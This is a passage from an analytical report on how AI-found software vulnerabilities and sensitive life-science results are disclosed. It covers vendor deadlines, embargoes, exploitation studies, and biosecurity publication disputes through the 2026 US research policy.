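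Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the vendor for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. It usually accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, which gives maintainers a small incentive to call a serious flaw moderate and gain 15 days. The deadlines do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic has not said what deadline applies to those.

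Project Zero has removed most of the exceptions to its disclosure deadline. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. It will publish on the deadline whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Silvanovich rejects shorter deadlines for severe flaws because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it.

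The two organisations also disagree about how long to wait after a patch before publishing the details. A patch shows which lines of code the vendor changed, and Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can work out the flaw from this almost immediately. If so, withholding the details mainly keeps defenders from learning them. Under Project Zero's new rule, a vendor that releases a patch on day 10 gives its users 80 days before the details come out, while one that waits until day 89 gives them a single day. The old rule gave both sets of users 30 days, so the new one rewards early patching more. Anthropic's 30-day wait still makes sense if many attackers can't yet reconstruct a flaw from its patch. Silvanovich leaves some room for that possibility by calling instant exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of what attackers do.

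When Project Zero consulted vendors, they objected that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that vendors might put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in steps.

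Its own tracker lists 84 reports from 2026 that were at least 30 days old on 3 November, and vendors had resolved 18 of them within 30 days. Of the 74 that were at least 60 days old, vendors had resolved 32 within 60 days. These vendors had 90 days and may simply have used them, as Arora, Telang and Xu's model would predict. They could probably go faster, but they would have to be much faster to meet a 30-day deadline.

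Under OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, published in October 2026, maintainers decide who hears about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The plan draws on OpenAI's work on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while security companies prepared protections ahead of the announcement. The work took two months, about twice as long as Anthropic normally allows for a critical flaw. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaws, reported them, and joined the effort. Those two months would have been much more dangerous if the second finder had been a criminal.

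### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

Anthropic's new deadlines apply to a very large number of flaws, many of them found by Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, the company gave managed access to this model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It also committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In October it moved the participants into a broader scheme with three levels of access, which other security teams can apply to join.

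At the launch, Anthropic described a few flaws that vendors had already patched, such as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others, it published only hash commitments. Outsiders couldn't yet check Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws, but they can check it gradually against the public ledger as disclosure windows close and Anthropic publishes the details. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, its hash stays in the ledger with a note, so Anthropic can't remove a mistaken finding unnoticed.

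The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the code. To settle which of two researchers found a flaw first, someone would need a copy of the ledger that an outsider had saved at the time.

The ledger's headline figures also show how slowly findings turn into repairs.

| Position on 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
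|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Some reports were recent, so the share should rise, but users may not have installed the patches that were released. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, so these reports may include false alarms. Some of the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

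Findings also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and it had not passed on about 4,100 of the findings that the outside firms had confirmed. Other people had already reported some of these flaws, but many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

To reduce the burden on maintainers, Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. In November it was still withholding serious flaws past the old 90-day limit, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline speeds up repairs only if vendors believe publication will follow, so repeated extensions would weaken it. But if Anthropic published every overdue flaw on time, it could expose more unfixed flaws to attackers than maintainers could deal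 with.

### Do the 90-day norm and embargoes survive AI?

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that the assumptions behind the 90-day norm have all failed. The Decoder summarises his case in *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. When Anand reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free, the vendor replied that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. People willing to exploit the flaw had probably found it too. Anand also used a model to turn a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in half an hour, a task that used to take skilled engineers days.

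Embargoes can fail even faster. In spring 2026, a researcher and the distributors of Linux, an operating system that runs most servers, agreed to keep a serious flaw secret for five days while the distributors prepared patches together. Within hours, other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw, and no distributor had a patch ready.

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, was tempted to give up on embargoes for flaws found with AI. Stanley reasoned that other people could find these flaws just as easily, and that AI companies might train their models on the private reports people paste into them. Dahlman (2026) disagreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, arguing that leaks through training data are not the main concern because the security mailing lists in question allow embargoes of at most 14 days, much less time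 than it takes to train a new model.

Dahlman also distinguished between a flaw that a small model can find on a home computer and one that Anthropic finds by spending tens of thousands of dollars. The second may stay secret for some time. Dahlman further argued that AI speeds up the reporting of flaws more than it speeds up secure repairs, and that ending an embargo doesn't produce a fix any sooner. It slows everything down by forcing programmers to drop what they are doing for each new report. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) similarly argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

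Anand's examples show that some flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days, but they are a few striking cases, and the flaw in the online shop may have been unusually easy to find. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is increasing but does not publish a rate, so nobody can say what share of flaws would stay secret for a month. In the meantime, Dahlman's distinction suggests that a researcher could run a cheap, widely available model on the same code and keep the embargo very short if the model finds the flaw. If only an expensive model can find it, a longer embargo is easier to justify.

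Dahlman is right that ending an embargo does not produce more patches. It may still help users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature. Whether it does more good than harm also depends on how many attackers act on what they read.

### Two findings in cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, after experts had spent two years reviewing the scheme. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication put no users at risk. It let other cryptographers examine the full argument, and the people choosing the standard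 needed to know about the attack before anyone relied on HAWK. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, PostQuantum.com reported.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in algorithms already in use, but withheld the algorithms' names and their own methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but brought forward their own adoption of the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. Every organisation that uses an affected algorithm has to replace it in its own systems, so a single patch can't fix the weakness. Publishing the methods would have exposed all these organisations at once, and few could have responded quickly.

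This secrecy has drawbacks that the HAWK publication did not. Outside experts can't check the work, although The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the findings as new and valid. Organisations also can't tell which systems to replace first. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the announcement, and only a report in the *Financial Times* established that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. Schneier had worried about this kind of reaction in 2025, when Project Zero began announcing flaws without indicating how severe they were.

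The warning may also help attackers a little, because any group with a comparable model now knows there is something to find. The companies' silence gives everyone else time to switch, but nobody knows how much time.

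## Do published software flaws lead to more attacks or faster repairs?

Publishing software flaws seems to lead to both more attacks and faster repairs. Most of the studies that measured these effects date from before 2018, and people can now find a flaw or turn one into an attack far faster. The studies' figures are therefore out of date, though some of their findings still hold.

### Do vendors repair published flaws faster?

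Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, who helped build the model of deadlines described above, worked with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang to test whether publicity speeds up repairs. Their paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If a vendor would otherwise have needed another 100 days on average, publicity would cut that to a little over 40. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than companies that kept their code private. The speed of open-source projects is some evidence against the worry that volunteers have too little reason to hurry, though those volunteers were not dealing with the volume of reports that AI now produces.

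Shape of Code (2016), a blog, used data that Arora and colleagues had shared to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch. The plot did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. This doesn't refute the 2010 result, because a simple plot can't separate the effect of publicity from differences between the flaws. If researchers report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those fastest, privately reported flaws will be patched quickly even if publicity also speeds repairs. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity but couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

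A flaw often affects several companies' products, and the companies rarely patch it at the same time. In 2023, Lin, Hassan and Adams found that patches for shared flaws came out a median of four days after disclosure, and that the last patch typically followed the first by 35 days or more. In the meantime, attackers can study the first patch to find the flaw in products that haven't been patched.

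### What happens to attacks after disclosure?

The best-known evidence that publication increases attacks comes from Bilge and Dumitras (2012). *Before We Knew It* used data from the antivirus company Symantec to study "zero-day" attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is public. Bilge and Dumitras identified malicious files that exploited publicly listed flaws, then searched the download records of 11 million computers to see when each file first appeared. They identified a zero-day attack when a file was circulating before the flaw's disclosure date.

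"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) reports 18 software flaws between 2008 and 2011 that attackers exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. For 11 of them, this earlier exploitation had not been known. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached at most 102 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

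This rise doesn't show that publication caused more harm overall. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before the day of disclosure and antivirus detections after it. That change of method probably can't explain a 100,000-fold increase, but it could explain a small one. The figures also count attempts, and a larger share of attempts fail after disclosure, because antivirus programs can recognise the attack and some users have installed the patch.

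Each secret attack probably also did more damage, since attackers tend to save an unknown flaw for a valuable target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies use a secret flaw ten times a month and succeed nine times, doing $1 million of damage each time, or $9 million a month. After publication, the spies move on and ordinary criminals take over, but only 2% of their attempts succeed and each success does $5,000 of damage. Publication then increases the monthly damage only if the number of attacks rises more than 9,000-fold. Bilge and Dumitras report a range of increases that extends well below and well above that.

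Attackers who expect a secret flaw to be disclosed may rush to use it first. The people behind a 2011 attack on the security company RSA sent their exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. Some of the harm caused by disclosure may therefore occur before the disclosure itself, and anyone comparing attacks before and after would mistake it for harm caused by secrecy.

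Finally, attackers were already using all 18 flaws, so publishing them exposed secret attacks. Publishing a flaw that no attacker knows about doesn't have this benefit, and we can't infer from the study how many attacks would follow.

### The notice, the patch and the exploit

A disclosure can include a notice that a flaw exists, a patch that repairs it and a working exploit. Bilge and Dumitras couldn't separate the effects of these three. They had public exploit release dates for only four of the 18 flaws, and all four were within a day of the disclosure.

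A notice without an exploit may be enough to get a vendor to fix a flaw faster. CERT/CC published notices without exploits, while SecurityFocus ran a mailing list where people often posted them. Arora and colleagues found that vendors fixed the flaws CERT/CC published faster than those it did not. They suggested that CERT/CC's flaws may have been more important and that it had better contacts with vendors, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that vendors needed to see a published exploit before acting.

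Bilge and Dumitras cite a study by Stefan Frei of flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007, which found that 94% of the exploits in three public archives were created within 30 days of disclosure. Attacks on real users took longer to appear. Of the flaws that attackers eventually used against the computers in Symantec's data, only 42% were exploited within 30 days of disclosure.

The patch and the exploit behind the WannaCry worm of 2017 were released at different times, so their effects can be compared. In March, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit for the flaw, and in May criminals used it in a worm that spread around the world. The patch alone had led to no such outbreak. This is only one case, and an intelligence agency's exploit is likely to be more reliable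 than the demonstrations researchers usually publish. Still, it supports releasing a patch and holding back the exploit, provided that attackers can't easily build the exploit from the patch.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017 gave very different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined 207 flaws that a private research group had collected over 14 years. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined 2,679 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it.

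| | RAND's private stock | Chrome | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the sample | 207 | 1,798 | 352 |
| Found by someone else within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Found by someone else within a year | 5.7% | 10.8% | 21.9% |

Even after 14 years, according to CyberScoop, other people had found only 40% of the flaws in RAND's sample.

Much of the gap comes from what each study could observe. The flaws RAND studied came from specialists who wanted to use them and keep them secret, and who therefore had reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. RAND also counted a flaw as rediscovered only if it became public, so it would have missed any rediscovery that stayed secret. The people in the other study reported flaws to vendors, often for a reward, and many searched the same popular programs with similar tools.

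The higher figures may still be too low. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the patch, since people have little reason to report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. Some records were also incomplete. Two parties found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them. Duplicate reports may also be more common for less severe flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, received duplicate reports for 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category and 28.1% in the next.

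The first version of the study, from July 2017, overstated some rediscovery rates because it counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing had generated or that one person had filed twice. Fixing this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. In that version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this estimate from the revision because nobody outside the government knows what its secret flaws are like.

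The difference between the two studies affects whether secrecy or publication is better. In the exposure model above, immediate publication was better for an ordinary software flaw if attackers would rediscover it more than about once every sixteen years. At a steady pace, RAND's 5.7% a year means one rediscovery every seventeen years, so secrecy and publication are about equal. The Chrome figure means one every nine years and the Android figure one every four, so publication is better at both rates. However, most of the people in these two samples were not attackers, and over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report rather than at a steady pace. If attackers follow the same pattern, the first few weeks of an embargo are the riskiest.

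### Dirty Frag: an exploit built from a public patch

The five-day Linux embargo that collapsed within hours in spring 2026 shows how quickly a patch can reveal a flaw. At the end of April, researchers published Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take complete control of it. Another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, realised that related flaws remained. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim privately reported two of them on 29 and 30 April to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Kim also sent patches to the developers' public mailing list. Linux developers commonly repair a flaw in public but explain its importance only in private.

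On 7 May Kim sent the full details to the distributors' private list, with an embargo until 12 May. The same day, someone else published an exploit for one of the two flaws. The distributors agreed that the embargo no longer made sense, and Kim published everything, including the details of the other flaw. On 8 May Greg KH, one of the kernel's maintainers, confirmed in a message titled *Dirty Frag* (2026) that the latest updates fixed the first flaw but that no released version of the kernel fixed the second.

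News reports described this as a broken embargo, but the exploit's author, who uses the name SiCk, disagreed. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a message to a public security mailing list, SiCk (2026) reported writing the exploit after reading the public patch. Another researcher had already remarked publicly that the patch seemed to fix a flaw like Copy Fail. SiCk reported having no contact with anyone who knew the embargoed details and not having heard of the 12 May date, and apologised to Kim. This is SiCk's own account and covers only SiCk's exploit, so it can't rule out a leak elsewhere, but the patch was enough to write an exploit without one.

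The final version of that patch is dated 5 May, so SiCk needed two days at most. SiCk called such work standard practice and did not mention using AI. Replying as a Gentoo Linux developer in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, James (2026) thought the episode revealed a lot about how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. AI can make this faster still. Himanshu Anand used it to turn the React patch into an exploit in half an hour. RAND's announcement, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), gave a median of 22 days to build an exploit, but the times aren't directly comparable because RAND's group had no patch to guide it and wanted exploits reliable enough for real operations. Still, Frei's 30 days is no longer a safe estimate of how long defenders have, and holding back an exploit protects users less than it did in 2017.

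The first patches for Dirty Frag were also public on the developers' mailing list a week before the distributors, who are supposed to learn of a flaw first, received the details. Extending the embargo to flaws with a public patch might make this worse, because distributors would have to hold back their updates until it ended, while attackers could work out the flaw from the patch.

At least one other person found part of Dirty Frag without reading Kim's report. Reconix, a security company, lists a report of one of the flaws that Kuan-Ting Chen made nine hours after Kim's, and SiCk also credits them both. The short gap is less surprising because researchers had just learned from Copy Fail where to look. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reported three serious flaws of this type in Linux within a few weeks. When a published flaw draws people to the code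 around it, related flaws are much harder to keep secret for a while.

For flaws like these, RAND's figure of 0.87% within 90 days is now a poor guide. It may still be about right for flaws that only a few specialists, or a very expensive AI model, can find. Testing that would require a new count from a private stock of flaws, and the groups that hold such stocks have little reason to share the results.

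Attackers seem to have used Dirty Frag. SecurityWeek reported that they might already be exploiting it, and Microsoft (2026) described active attacks. Measuring how much the publication contributed would require counting the attacks before 7 May, as Bilge and Dumitras did for older flaws.

Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, passed on Kim's analysis that the patch had accidentally created another way to take control of a machine, which remained open for about nine days. Whether the patch was to blame is disputed, but Bilge and Dumitras cite an earlier study in which over 10% of security patches had bugs of their own. Pressure to repair flaws faster could increase that share if it leaves less time for testing.

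### Most published flaws never come under attack

Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but by its count the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

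The increases that Bilge and Dumitras found therefore shouldn't be applied to a typical flaw, because they studied flaws that attackers had already chosen. Nearly all published flaws attract no known attack, and this has remained true since AI models began finding flaws in large numbers.

A steady share of a much larger total still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, attackers would have used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. So far, the share has not halved as the total doubled, which it would have done if attackers could handle only a fixed number of flaws a year. Nor has it risen, as it should have if the difficulty of building exploits had been the main thing holding attackers back, since AI has made that easier. However, attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn. VulnCheck can also count only the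 attacks that someone has noticed, and 11 of the 18 secret attacks in Symantec's data went unnoticed until Bilge and Dumitras searched four years of records.

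## How have the life sciences handled papers that could help build weapons?

Biologists have published most of their worrying results in full, although the exposure model above would favour caution. A software researcher who finds a flaw can often get a patch from the vendor within months. A biologist who finds a way to make a virus more dangerous usually has nobody comparable to contact, and the remedy, if there is one, is a vaccine or drug that may take years to develop and then has to reach millions of people.

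Governments have rarely had a way to stop the publication of papers that could help build weapons. Lewis and colleagues describe a 1985 US decision that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. The government could classify dangerous work or control its export, but critics have called both tools unsuitable for biology. When a university laboratory has submitted an alarming paper, its authors and a journal editor have usually decided whether to publish it.

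### Mousepox and the editors' statement

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that someone might alter smallpox to escape its vaccine. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government considered publishing the work safer than withholding it, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

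Critics answered that information about manipulating a virus like smallpox could only endanger the public. Another group at the same institution objected to the experiment itself because they thought the result was predictable. If they were right, experts learned little from the paper that they couldn't have worked out themselves, though it may still have helped less capable people. Some security experts welcomed the paper because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think publishing to raise the alarm needs a stronger justification here, since the worst outcome would be a release of vaccine-resistant smallpox.

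Some researchers are also said to have destroyed their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published it. If that is true, the well-known cases are a skewed sample, because they include only scientists who decided to publish.

Later in 2001, someone sent anthrax through the US mail, and journals came under pressure to show that they could police themselves. In February 2003, 32 editors issued a joint statement at a scientific meeting in Denver. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reported that the editors asked journals to set up ways to review security concerns and to remove information dangerous to the public. They also wanted papers to keep enough detail for other scientists to verify the results. An editor often can't do both, because checking an experiment takes mostly the same details as repeating it. The statement left each journal to decide how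 to handle this conflict.

The following year, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, listed seven kinds of experiment that could make biological weapons easier to develop. The National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) describes how this led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board could recommend that a journal withhold material but could not order it to.

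### The 1918 influenza virus

The board's first test came in 2005, when two journals were about to publish papers on the influenza virus that killed at least 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The *Nature* paper contained the last of the virus's gene sequences. The *Science* paper reported that scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the recovered genes to rebuild the virus.

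Shortly before publication, the US health department asked the board to look at the work. The board supported full publication, and the authors added a passage on the work's value to public health. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, complained in an editorial titled "Better Never Than Late" that the government had asked so late.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected in the *New York Times* that the genome of the 1918 influenza virus amounted to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They wanted the government to share such sequences only with scientists who had suitable safeguards, a form of managed access. Supporters of publication replied that without the sequence, researchers could not learn what had made the virus so deadly or test drugs and vaccines against it. They also expected most people to have some immunity, because related viruses had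 circulated for decades. That made the 1918 virus less dangerous than a completely new one, but nobody could be sure by how much.

### H5N1: from redaction to full publication

Biologists came closest to redacting a major paper on security grounds in the dispute over H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it does. Lewis and colleagues cite a World Health Organization (WHO) count in which 454 of 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections had died. The true death rate is probably lower, because mild cases are less likely to reach a laboratory, but the 1918 flu pandemic was catastrophic with a rate of about 2.5%. H5N1 had not caused a pandemic because it did not spread reliably from person to person.

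In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 contagious between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. The US government had funded the work. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

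**The call for redaction.** In December 2011, the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Lewis and colleagues describe this as advice not to publish the papers, but the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), the record of a workshop, describes it as a call for redaction. The difference matters because the board wanted to warn everyone while giving the details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The journals delayed publication while governments looked for a way to do this. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

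In February, the WHO brought together 22 people in Geneva, most of them influenza specialists. They concluded that the papers should be published in full after a delay, during which the public could learn more about the work and experts could review laboratory safety. They considered redaction impractical because nobody had a system for deciding who would receive the missing details or for keeping those people from passing them on. Countries that had supplied virus samples might also object if scientists elsewhere withheld the results from them.

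The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers, and reversed its earlier vote. It supported publishing Kawaoka's in full unanimously, and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised text made clear that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it, contrary to what many people had assumed. The board also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health agencies monitor bird flu, and US officials described legal obstacles to sharing the details selectively. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained in a letter to the government that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

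The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the revised paper to *Science* in the United States, under European Union rules meant to stop the spread of weapons technology. Unlike the advisory board's recommendation, a refusal would have been legally binding. Fouchier argued that the work fell under the rules' exemption for basic scientific research. He at first threatened to send the paper without a licence, then applied under protest, and the government granted one in April. Erasmus Medical Center went to court to avoid setting a precedent. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

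*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

The best argument for redaction was that the possible harm was enormous and irreversible, while few people needed the exact details. Opponents of publication thought the sequences would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a dangerous strain. Some also thought the scientists had created a new risk.

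The best argument for publication was that the same virus might evolve naturally. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though not all in the same one, so publishing them would let health agencies watch for them. This benefit depends on laboratories sequencing samples from infected birds fast enough to give warning, and on someone acting on the results. But sharing the details only with a private list of approved readers could easily leave out the local laboratory that first encounters the virus.

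The two teams' similar results also suggest that others could have made the discovery independently. But both teams came from among the best influenza laboratories in the world, so their success is weak evidence about whether less skilled people could have made it. Those people are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, and redaction was mainly meant to keep the details from them.

### The botulinum toxin paper

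In 2013, the researchers who reported a new botulinum toxin themselves asked to withhold its sequence. The journal agreed because, in its words, "no antitoxins as yet have been developed" against the toxin.

The other laboratories' tests showed that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, and that the toxin's sequence was less unusual than the first papers had suggested. The sequence could then be published, because the danger that had justified withholding it no longer applied.

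The redaction also made that condition harder to meet. Lewis and colleagues point out that lack of access to the sequence and the toxin reduced the number of groups that could work on a treatment. In a commentary on the later tests, Paul Keim argued that scientists should limit dangerous research but must also let others develop protection. He called it "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". A laboratory that withholds a sequence keeps it from rival scientists even if it has no such motive. An independent body could have reduced this problem by holding the sequence and passing it to qualified laboratories from the start.

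Lewis and colleagues think the benefits of at least limited disclosure may have outweighed the risks. Past weapons programmes had struggled to spread even very lethal toxins over large areas, so the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe.

### Horsepox

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta, who had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. The pharmaceutical company Tonix had paid for the work, hoping to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but critics such as the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz feared that the paper would show others how to recreate smallpox. They also doubted the need for another vaccine, since safer ones than the original already existed.

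Evans argued that scientists had known for years that the synthesis was possible, and that governments would not prepare until someone proved it. His argument resembles the case for demonstrating an attack to a vendor who won't fix a flaw. It supports announcing that the synthesis had succeeded, which Evans had already done at a WHO meeting in 2016. It gives less support to publishing the methods, which officials did not need to act.

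The paper reached *PLOS ONE* after two other journals had rejected it. *Science* told the authors that it offered too little new biological knowledge to justify the administrative work of a dual-use review. *PLOS ONE*'s committee for dual-use papers concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published the paper in full. Because each journal could decide only for itself, the authors needed only one acceptance.

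### US oversight from 2012 to 2026

During the H5N1 dispute, the US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research whose results could readily be misapplied to cause serious harm. The 2012 policy, and a 2014 policy for universities and other institutions, applied only to seven kinds of experiment with listed pathogens or toxins. Lewis and colleagues object that hazardous work can easily fall outside such lists. Horsepox, for example, was not on the list of pathogens. A separate 2017 policy covered federal funding for work that might create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

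In May 2024, the White House science office combined these rules into one policy covering two categories: dual-use research of concern, and research that could make pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic. Scientists would have had to check whether their projects fell into either category. If one did, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required them to work with a review committee at their institution on a plan to reduce the risks. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, note that the policy also banned federal funding for such work in seven countries, including China and Russia.

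Universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he blamed the previous administration for insufficient oversight. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the policy and stopped accepting new funding applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but came out on 20 July 2026.

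*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) formally replaced the 2024 policy and the three earlier ones. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that has, or is likely to have, one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's effect or bringing back an extinct pathogen. If a project might meet this definition, an independent board must review it before the government funds it. The policy covers any biological agent that fits the definition, so a pathogen no longer has to be on a list.

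If this policy had been in force at the time of the earlier cases, it would probably have stopped only two of the five projects.

| Project | Who did the work | Likely position under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Australian researchers | Has a listed outcome, but no US federal funding |
| 1918 influenza | US government scientists and colleagues | Federal funding banned |
| H5N1 | Dutch and US laboratories with US federal money | Federal funding banned |
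| Botulinum toxin | Scientists at a California state laboratory | Probably allowed, because they found the toxin in a patient and did not create it |
| Horsepox | Canadian researchers with company money | Has a listed outcome, but no US federal funding |

The two bans assume that reviewers would have thought the research could seriously harm society, which some virologists would dispute.

The policy places few requirements on publication. Authors must describe their precautions and the status of their institution's review if a journal asks them to declare sensitive research. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual, but neither has to. A plan for reducing a project's risks can include warning a journal before submitting the paper. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*,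 the health department's summary, emphasises that the policy is not meant to impede publication.

However, the policy counts an information hazard as a possible serious harm to society. The government may therefore consider what readers could learn from an experiment when deciding whether to fund it. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the use of AI to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern.

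Much of the system was still not in place in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up the independent board and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish detailed guidance. Projects that NIH has flagged as possibly dangerous stay paused until both are in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the NIH guidance as pending. Researchers know that the government won't fund dangerous gain-of-function work, but they may not yet know which projects will count.

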